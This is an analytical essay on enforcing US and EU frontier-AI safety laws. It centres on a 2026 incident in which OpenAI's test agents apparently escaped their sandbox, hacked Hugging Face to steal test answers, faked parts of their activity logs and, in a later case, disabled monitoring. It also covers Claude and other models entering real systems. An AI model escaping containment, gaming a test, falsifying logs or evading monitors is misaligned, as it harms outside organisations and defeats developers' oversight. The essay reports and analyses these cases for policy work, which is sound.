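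OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending its framework, as the act allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan puts the possible penalties in the millions of dollars, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find several violations to reach that range.

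Anyone making a similar complaint now may first have to show that the broken promise is in the Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document that OpenAI published in May to comply with the law.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its most advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. The models ran as agents, which can use tools and carry out long tasks without further instructions, and OpenAI meant to keep them in an isolated environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

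The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for lawmakers, quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, or about 3,500 a day. According to Hugging Face's analysis, most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but no human could have worked as fast. Mission Local, summarizing an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board the agents were using and that 700 joined the attack.

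Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. At an August 10 hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI told California lawmakers that the company had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its own customers' data, or that the agents had gained broad access to Hugging Face customers' data (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

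The direct damage therefore seems to have been modest for an attack of this size, but it disrupted both companies' work. OpenAI halted the tests and redesigned its testing environment. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data. A program leader at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory testified at the hearing that the company had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. The safeguards that frameworks require can thus hinder defenders, which is an argument for giving vetted defenders wider access.

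It is less clear what OpenAI knew before the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the company had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack and had not fixed the problem in time. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. But METR and Redwood had access only to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive its security failures had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

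The best independent account therefore covers what the agents did much better than what OpenAI did. That limits its value for enforcement, since a court applying SB 53 would mainly look at what OpenAI had promised and whether its staff had done it.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, who manages Anthropic's policy on cyber threats, told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open, so Claude reached these systems without breaking out of the test environment. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and the real organizations had names very similar to those of the invented targets.

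Anthropic announced the three cases on July 30 and had disclosed a fourth by September 9, according to its September assessment. Meta disclosed a similar incident within days of OpenAI. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed.

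These cases differ in how much they show about the models. OpenAI's agents defeated controls the company had built to contain them, while Anthropic's main failure was a badly configured test. The difference hardly mattered to the organizations whose systems the models entered, so a law concerned with harm to outsiders would need to cover both kinds of case.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Anthropic found its three cases only because another company's announcement gave it a reason to look, and SB 53 does not expressly require companies to search old test records. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from the other developers did not mean they had nothing to report, and Meta and Google later disclosed cases of their own.

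Guru said that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and suggested that lawmakers consider whether the training threshold was still set at the right level. Guru may have meant that the model was no longer among the most capable, not that it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If it was trained with fewer, SB 53 would not have required the incident to be reported, whatever damage it did.

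### Why California did not require a report

At the hearing, Snow said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53 and that the state's information came from voluntary public disclosures. His office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow did not say which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, cited 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The background paper describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither she nor the paper mentions the one kind of critical safety incident that requires no injury or damage, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

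Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, but that the answer is far from clear. To fall into the category, an incident must meet three conditions.

| Condition | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
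| It happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not attacks on real companies | The agents were in an evaluation, and OpenAI had asked them to hack |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Models carried out a real attack without human direction | The damage was small and far from mass injury or $1 billion in losses |

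The act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to bring out the deceptive behavior. A company that tests whether a model can hack has not necessarily tested whether it will deceive the people running the test, so KQED's report that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better.

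The evidence of deception has also become stronger since July, when they noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local's summary, METR found in its August report that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as merely using every available means to solve a problem.

The third condition remains the most difficult. Arnold and Llerena think the incident is too remote from a disaster on the scale the act describes. The state could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. An official would have to decide whether a successful attack on one technology company made a far larger attack materially more likely.

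Snow's conclusion is defensible, but his brief explanation does not settle the matter. The developer also has to make the initial decision about whether to report, often before anyone has established whether the model was being deceptive or how dangerous the incident was. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information, so the legal duty to report should not depend on already having it.

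A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. By their account, the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. OpenAI voluntarily published more. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' public accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

Bauer-Kahan also asked Snow whether the state's new reporting portal had received any reports. He answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but did not say whether any company had filed a report. After the break-ins, the office had briefed developers on their reporting obligations, and it was writing procedures for handling reports. The state was still learning to run the system seven months after the act took effect. Companies may have had nothing they were legally required to report, so Snow's answer is not evidence that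 they were ignoring the law.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect. New York is better placed to respond because its new office can require additional reports.

### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the act. In a LinkedIn post, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

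The proposal addresses a weakness in SB 53. The unreleased model in the July test had not reached the stage at which the act requires a public report. The act's rules on internal use apply earlier, but they let large developers decide how closely to watch for a break-in during training runs and tests.

However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It would cover conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, as in the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover a model that shut down a water plant without reading any confidential files, or one that only disabled the monitoring inside its developer's own network. OpenAI's request for stronger cybersecurity would help with the last case but would not classify it as a serious incident.

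Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the rules to cover monitoring as well as reporting. A company could detect a break-in under a monitoring duty and still have no obligation to tell the state, unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Fortune that the expense could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. When OpenAI opposed state requirements in 2025, it similarly argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. By August 2026, OpenAI said its own new precautions had required substantial engineering work and computing power, and had delayed its research.

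The strength of the moat argument depends on which companies the amendment would cover. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, they would barely affect startups but would affect OpenAI's larger rivals. If they applied to every frontier developer, Kimura's concern would be more serious. Even then, an agent that breaks into a hospital's systems does the same damage whether its developer is large or small. Kimura acknowledged that the proposal might be necessary even if it gave OpenAI an advantage.

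### The states turn to older laws

In a letter dated August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI that it might have violated existing consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve its records of the incident and any earlier ones, and demanded that it protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

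They also asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. A temporary halt made sense after a failure of this kind, but a long one would conflict with the frameworks, which depend on such tests to establish whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. A company that stopped testing but kept developing might break the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Lindsay argued at the California hearing that the lesson was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". That is persuasive as long as OpenAI can contain the models it tests, which the attorneys general doubted.

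California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further on November 16 and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarizes Guardian and BBC reports, reports that the suit also includes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

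The complaint goes beyond the July attack, alleging that OpenAI's models ignore instructions, cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems that monitor them, and carry out cyberattacks on outsiders. It says the company's public promises about safety and security were therefore deceptive. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", but the Guardian's report does not describe the others.

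Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI could therefore have lost control of its models 80 times, in the sense used in Bonta's lawsuit, without having to report any of those incidents under that category.

One of Bonta's examples comes closer to fitting the act's category for deception. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so outside an evaluation, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for tests designed to elicit the behavior. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

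Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. These remedies help explain why he might prefer the older laws. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only civil penalties when a developer breaks its framework or misleads the public, and does not expressly authorize injunctions. Those penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to hand over profits could cost far more, although the state would have to work out which profits came from unsafe testing rather than ordinary chatbot sales.

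Boone's report does not mention a claim under SB 53. If OpenAI's framework had promised closer monitoring than the company carried out, that could violate the law even though the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

California can also bring claims under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Because the law covers unlawful practices, the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. A deception claim overlaps with SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the state does not have to connect the statement to a catastrophic risk.

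OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support the first point, but they do not resolve the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, which depends on what OpenAI said and knew.

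The nuisance claim is harder because the state has to connect a company's private tests with a danger to the public, and the one large attack so far did limited damage to one main victim. Bonta can argue that the agents chose their own target and might have chosen a hospital or a utility, while OpenAI can argue that it has since changed the conditions that made the attack possible. A judge who accepts the claim would then have to decide which safeguards OpenAI should have had. California gave up a general duty of reasonable care when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but this lawsuit would revive much the same inquiry under the older law of nuisance.

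Relying on what companies choose to reveal can also put the more open ones at a disadvantage. Bonta supported the complaint with OpenAI's October report and a study it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accused the company of a lack of transparency. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that do not. The state would have had less evidence against a rival that had disclosed nothing. This is a better argument for requiring every developer to report such incidents than for treating OpenAI leniently.

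### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Its AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. The office uses these requests to gather evidence before it decides whether to evaluate a model or take further action, so a request does not mean that it has found a violation. Checking the answers requires people who can judge a company's tests, and the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter doubted that the office had enough of them.

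The EU's duties had applied for almost a year when the attack took place, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice. Under the code, a company has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI knew by July 21 that its models were responsible, so if the breach was serious enough, the report was due by July 26, even if nobody was hurt.

OpenAI might argue that the duty did not cover its unreleased model, but that would be a weak defense for the incident as a whole because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Whether the incident was "serious" is more open to dispute because OpenAI says it found little damage, though it would be odd to call a multi-day intrusion into a company's production systems minor.

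On paper, the EU's rules fit the summer's incidents better than California's do, but whether they work better in practice is still unknown. Under the code, companies report to officials and not to the public, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed on time or what the AI Office did with the information. American officials might learn more. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so California could learn about a San Francisco company from EU officials.

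## Whether the duties can be written precisely enough to enforce

A legal duty can fail because a company cannot tell what it requires, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken it, or because the penalty is too small to matter. Each failure needs its own remedy. Clearer wording might have prevented the February complaint against OpenAI, which depended on an ambiguous passage in the company's framework. But it would not expose a company that secretly skipped a test, and it might not deter one that could easily afford the fine.

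### Hochul's memorandum

Governor Hochul made the clearest official complaint about vagueness when she signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025. She wrote in her memorandum (Approval Memo 76, according to BillTrack50) that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her as promising that companies would instead publish frameworks with "standardized criteria".

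She had a point about the text. The act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Willkie's client summary, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), repeats the phrase. A lawyer advising Alder, the hypothetical company, could not have looked up how much risk was unreasonable.

But Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with California's, according to Issie Lapowsky's report for Transformer, rather than making the demanding duties more specific. A person familiar with the negotiations told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025) that her proposal removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the requirement for detailed safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm. The same person said it also removed incident reporting,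 but the final law kept it, with a 72-hour deadline. Berman and Oberfield say that deadline survived strong efforts to extend it to 15 days.

The amended act is clearer about what a company must do, because a list of ten topics is easier to follow than a ban on unreasonable risk. But it gives no criteria for a good answer on any of them, so the "standardized criteria" mostly just list topics. If specificity had been the only concern, the legislature could have kept the original duty and let a regulator define "unreasonable" over time.

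### Constitutional objections

An unclear law can also violate the US Constitution. Under the Due Process Clause, a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not let officials enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test less strictly to business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses usually have the means and the motive to study a law before they act, and may be able to ask an agency what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when the penalties are civil.

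A duty to take reasonable care against mass casualties would probably pass that test, because the companies it would cover employ large legal teams and the phrase "reasonable care" is centuries old. The Court applies a stricter test when a vague law threatens free speech, and a developer might try to invoke it by arguing that a model's answers are speech.

SB 53 and its successors largely avoid the vagueness objection by requiring disclosure, but this exposes them to a First Amendment objection. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state has considerable freedom to require a company to include factual, uncontroversial information about its own services in its advertising. States have less freedom to compel opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court in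 California blocked a requirement for online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court treated the assessments as compelled speech even though they went to the state rather than the public.

A developer could make a similar argument about SB 53. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts, but a summary of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, and a company might object to publishing one at all. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws encouraged this argument by directing the Commerce Department to look for laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

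The argument is weaker against SB 53 than it was in the children's case. The court there worried that California was using companies' reports to influence which lawful content people could see. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it lets the company choose its own methods and conclusions. The state could present the reports as safety information about a product. The risk summaries, which outsiders need most, would still be the part most exposed to a challenge.

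### What negligence and safety law do with open standards

Defenders of open standards can point out that courts have long worked with them. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected a claim that a criminal antitrust statute was too vague. He wrote that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on estimating a matter of degree as a jury later will.

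Judges have also dealt with carelessness across an entire industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held that this was no defense, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could use the same reasoning if every AI developer chose a cutoff of ten networks.

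Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. A person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. In practice, courts compare the burden with the harm that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a better classifier would cost Alder $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack on a power grid from 1 percent to half a percent. It would prevent an average of $5 million in losses a year, so leaving it out would be careless. If both probabilities were a tenth as large, it would prevent an average of only $500,000 a year, and Alder could reasonably do without it.

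Safety regulators also use open standards. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The government writes detailed rules for particular hazards, such as unguarded machines, and uses the general duty for hazards that no rule covers.

So a standard can be open and still be enforceable. The difficulty is that courts usually work out what an open standard requires by deciding many cases about people who were hurt, and a law against catastrophes is supposed to prevent the first case. For frontier AI, the guidance would have to come from elsewhere, such as regulators, auditors or published research.

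### Starting with principles and hardening them into rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a way to supply that guidance before a disaster. They treat precision as a matter of degree and recommend setting it separately for each requirement. At first, a law would mostly state principles, such as reducing risk "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent experts would closely oversee how companies tried to meet them. As good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise, the law would become more specific.

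Some duties could be precise from the beginning. A regulator could copy the terms of software companies' well-established programs for reporting ordinary security flaws, which give legal protection to the people who find flaws and set deadlines after which they may publish them. Schuett and colleagues would keep the duty to prevent misuse quite abstract, because the best techniques keep changing. A standards body could instead specify the result, such as how well a model must resist attempts to get around its safeguards. Alder, for example, might have to ensure that no more than one such request in 200 succeeds, using whatever methods it chooses.

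Schuett and colleagues base their proposal on the assumptions that risks are changing and poorly understood, that safety practices are young, and that developers know more than anyone else about how to improve them. They also assume that regulators can judge whether a company's approach is adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that the few companies involved are rich enough to live with legal uncertainty. Finally, they assume that the companies' incentives do not match the public interest, but they admit that this supports both rules and principles. A company that would interpret a principle in its own favor might also look for ways to satisfy a rule without making anything safer.

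Most of these assumptions still look right two years later. The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful, because the people who led the drafting of the EU's safety code questioned whether the AI Office had enough staff. Schuett and colleagues thought regulators urgently needed this capacity, and suggested that some might even work permanently in developers' offices.

The EU's code comes closest to their plan, because it requires companies to keep risk acceptable and to send their reasoning to a regulator. California adopted the flexibility without the acceptable-risk requirement or the close oversight. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures. It requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that this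 is an advantage, because disclosure leaves more room for experimentation than rigid technical requirements. But experiments improve the law only if somebody compares the results and can turn the better practices into requirements. New York's new office can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency largely lacks that power, so any stricter requirements in California will mostly depend on the legislature.

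### Numerical risk limits

The most precise way to define acceptable risk is to put a number on it. One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986 is that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of sudden accidental death. In aviation, American and European guidance treats a failure that would destroy an airliner as acceptable only if it is "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per hour of flight. In 2001, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was above 1 in 5,000.

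That British figure is easy to compare with SB 53, whose threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Suppose a law applied the British limit to each frontier developer. For a developer at the limit, with exactly 50 deaths in an accident, the average toll would be 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01 deaths a year. The risk adds up across companies and years. If five developers were each at the limit for 20 years and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such accident would be 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^100, or about 2 percent. For an accident that killed 5,000 people, keeping the average toll at 0.01 would require a stricter limit of 1 in 500,000 a year.

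Calculating whether a factory or a frontier model meets the limit is a separate problem. The yearly probability of a successful biological attack made possible by Alder's model is roughly N × b × s, where N is the number of capable groups that try each year, b is the chance that a group gets past the safeguards, and s is the chance that the model's help turns a failure into a success. The table shows two sets of invented estimates.

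| | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year (N) | 0.2, or one every five years | 2 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (b) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the help makes the difference (s) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |

The two results are a factor of ten above and below the limit. Both sets use the same figure for safeguards, the only one of the three that Alder can measure reasonably well. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good count of N, and even those services may miss groups. The value of s depends on uplift, and the main laboratory trial's results were consistent with anything from a small negative effect to a doubling of a novice's chances.

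An accident-free record would not be enough to show that Alder's model meets a limit on yearly risk. It takes about 3/p years without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly probability of one is no higher than p. For a limit of 1 in 5,000, that is about 15,000 years of operation. The world's nuclear reactors have together accumulated roughly 20,000 years, but Alder may replace its model in six months.

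Nuclear engineers mostly avoid this problem by studying parts. Pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and then calculate which combinations would cause an accident. If each of two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, both will fail once in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. This assumption can be badly wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled almost all the plant's backup generators.

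Shared causes of failure are an even greater concern for AI because attackers look for them. A new way of disguising a question might get past both the model's training and its classifier, so multiplying the two failure rates would make Alder's safeguards look much better than they are. A model that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it would create a similar problem.

Even in nuclear power, the overall risk figures serve mainly as goals. Inspectors can more easily enforce the rules written with those figures in mind, such as how often a plant must test its generators. Numerical limits could be used the same way for AI. Companies would have to reveal their assumptions, so critics could ask, for example, why a company expects only one serious attempt every five years. If the limits were a pass-or-fail legal test, they would currently favor the companies that made the most convenient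 guesses.

### Safety cases

A safety case lets a company argue that a system is safe without reducing everything to a single number. Schuett and colleagues define it as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They suggest that a law might require one before a company releases a new frontier model.

Alder's main claim might be that general release would not make a successful attack on a utility materially more likely. Alder would support this with claims that the public version rarely helps attackers, that it can spot people who keep trying, and that thieves cannot easily steal the unprotected model. Evidence for the first of these would include the 200 test requests, of which two got through. A reviewer could then look for gaps. The test results are weak evidence about an attacker who uses a method that Alder's hired testers never tried,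 so Alder would need more evidence or a weaker claim.

This arrangement changes who has to prove what. When Anthropic explained in February 2026 why it was revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But those tests cannot show that the risk is high, either. Slower studies have not resolved the question, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer in this "zone of ambiguity" must wait or add safeguards if it needs a convincing safety case before release. Anthropic says it added safeguards, though SB 53 leaves the choice to the company.

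Safety cases have a mixed history. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, also had a safety case, but a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the safety case had missed serious hazards because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that has already announced a launch date would face a similar temptation to treat its safety case as paperwork.

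A safety case is therefore useful only if its reviewer has enough expertise to find a missing hazard and enough authority to reject the argument. Even then, an official can show that a company omitted or misstated a test result, but whether the whole argument is convincing remains a matter of judgment.

### What companies do with their own promises

The American state laws require companies to follow plans they write themselves. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would hold companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks and impose monetary penalties for breaking them.

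A precise promise works well as law because a court can check whether the company kept it. If a company promises to pause when its model takes over two networks, the state has a clear test to apply. But being held to that test also gives the company a reason to promise less next time. The companies' later revisions show how strong that incentive can be, although they don't show that legal penalties are the main cause of the changes.

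Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also turned the strongest security measures, designed to stop governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. In their place, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are expressly not "hard commitments", and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

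The company gave several reasons. It had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the higher requirements also looked impossible for a single company to meet, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the most demanding level of security "currently not possible". The company could have kept the promises by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

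GovAI points to another reason, which matters more for the design of laws. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to do so. Attaching a precise consequence to a measurement can make companies measure less honestly. If Alder loses $50 million whenever its model takes over a second network, its managers will be tempted to argue that one of the takeovers should not count.

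Some of the old promises were also less firm than they looked. GovAI notes that a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing safety commitments from any AI company.

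These changes came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic did not cite fear of penalties under the act as a reason for them. It had already written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the state's requirements. Anthropic says that framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and loss of control. GovAI found that Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. The legal document therefore covers some dangers that the better-known voluntary policy does not, which is a modest point in the law's favor. Anthropic also revised the voluntary policy four more times by July 8, after publishing only four versions in the previous two and a half years, so outsiders tracking its promises would have had to read a new text about once a month.

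OpenAI has mostly preferred looser wording. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company release a model with "High" capability once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on AI Lab Watch, criticizes the biological threshold for not making clear whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

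In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests. It also tightened its controls on network access and began preparing another version of its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The episode shows that companies can strengthen their plans as well as weaken them. It also shows the limits of writing a plan in advance, because the existing framework had not kept the model inside the test environment.

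A legislature could discourage weak promises by setting minimum requirements, since a company cannot lower a threshold that the law has fixed. It could also let companies keep more ambitious goals in separate documents, as Anthropic does with its roadmap. The public would learn more about those goals, but a court could not enforce them in the same way.

### Whether an outsider can detect a breach

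Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework or explained a change within 30 days, but other violations leave evidence only inside the company. If Alder reports that its model took over one network when it took over six, a reader of the published summary can't tell that the report is false.

ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that a central weakness of California's law is its lack of a systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

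*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims.

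ARI's view is closer to the text of the law on the second part. California receives incident reports and confidential summaries, but SB 53 does not create inspectors or require the independent audits that Illinois will have from 2028. The Carnegie report also recognizes that the state needs to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This suggests that California still has to create a system of verification.

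The report counts the level of detail in frameworks, and how officials triage incident information, among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The act leaves much of this open. A framework could describe Alder's cyber tests in one sentence, or it could give the number of networks, the tools and attempts allowed, the cutoff, and what happens when a model crosses it. The longer version would let an auditor repeat the test and would make later changes easy to spot. But it might show attackers where the defenses are weak, and Alder would have to amend it whenever its methods improved. The obvious compromise is to publish the cutoff and its consequences, and to give officials the sensitive details in confidence.

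SB 53 does most of the sorting in advance by defining a critical safety incident narrowly, so officials never receive reports that fall outside the definition. They could instead accept more reports and triage them by urgency. An agent still active in another company's systems would need attention within hours. A flaw that other developers probably share might call for a warning to all of them, while a contained failure could go into a database. This would require more staff, but officials could notice a pattern across ten minor failures that no single company would see.

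Several people involved in the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in these choices. One of its writers now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Their experience may help put the advice into practice, but their new jobs are also a reason to want other opinions.

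A report is of little use if nobody investigates it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must preserve. The duty to keep unredacted documents does not cover the activity logs that would show what an agent did. If Alder deleted its logs after 30 days and the state asked for them after 60, the report might be accurate but impossible to check.

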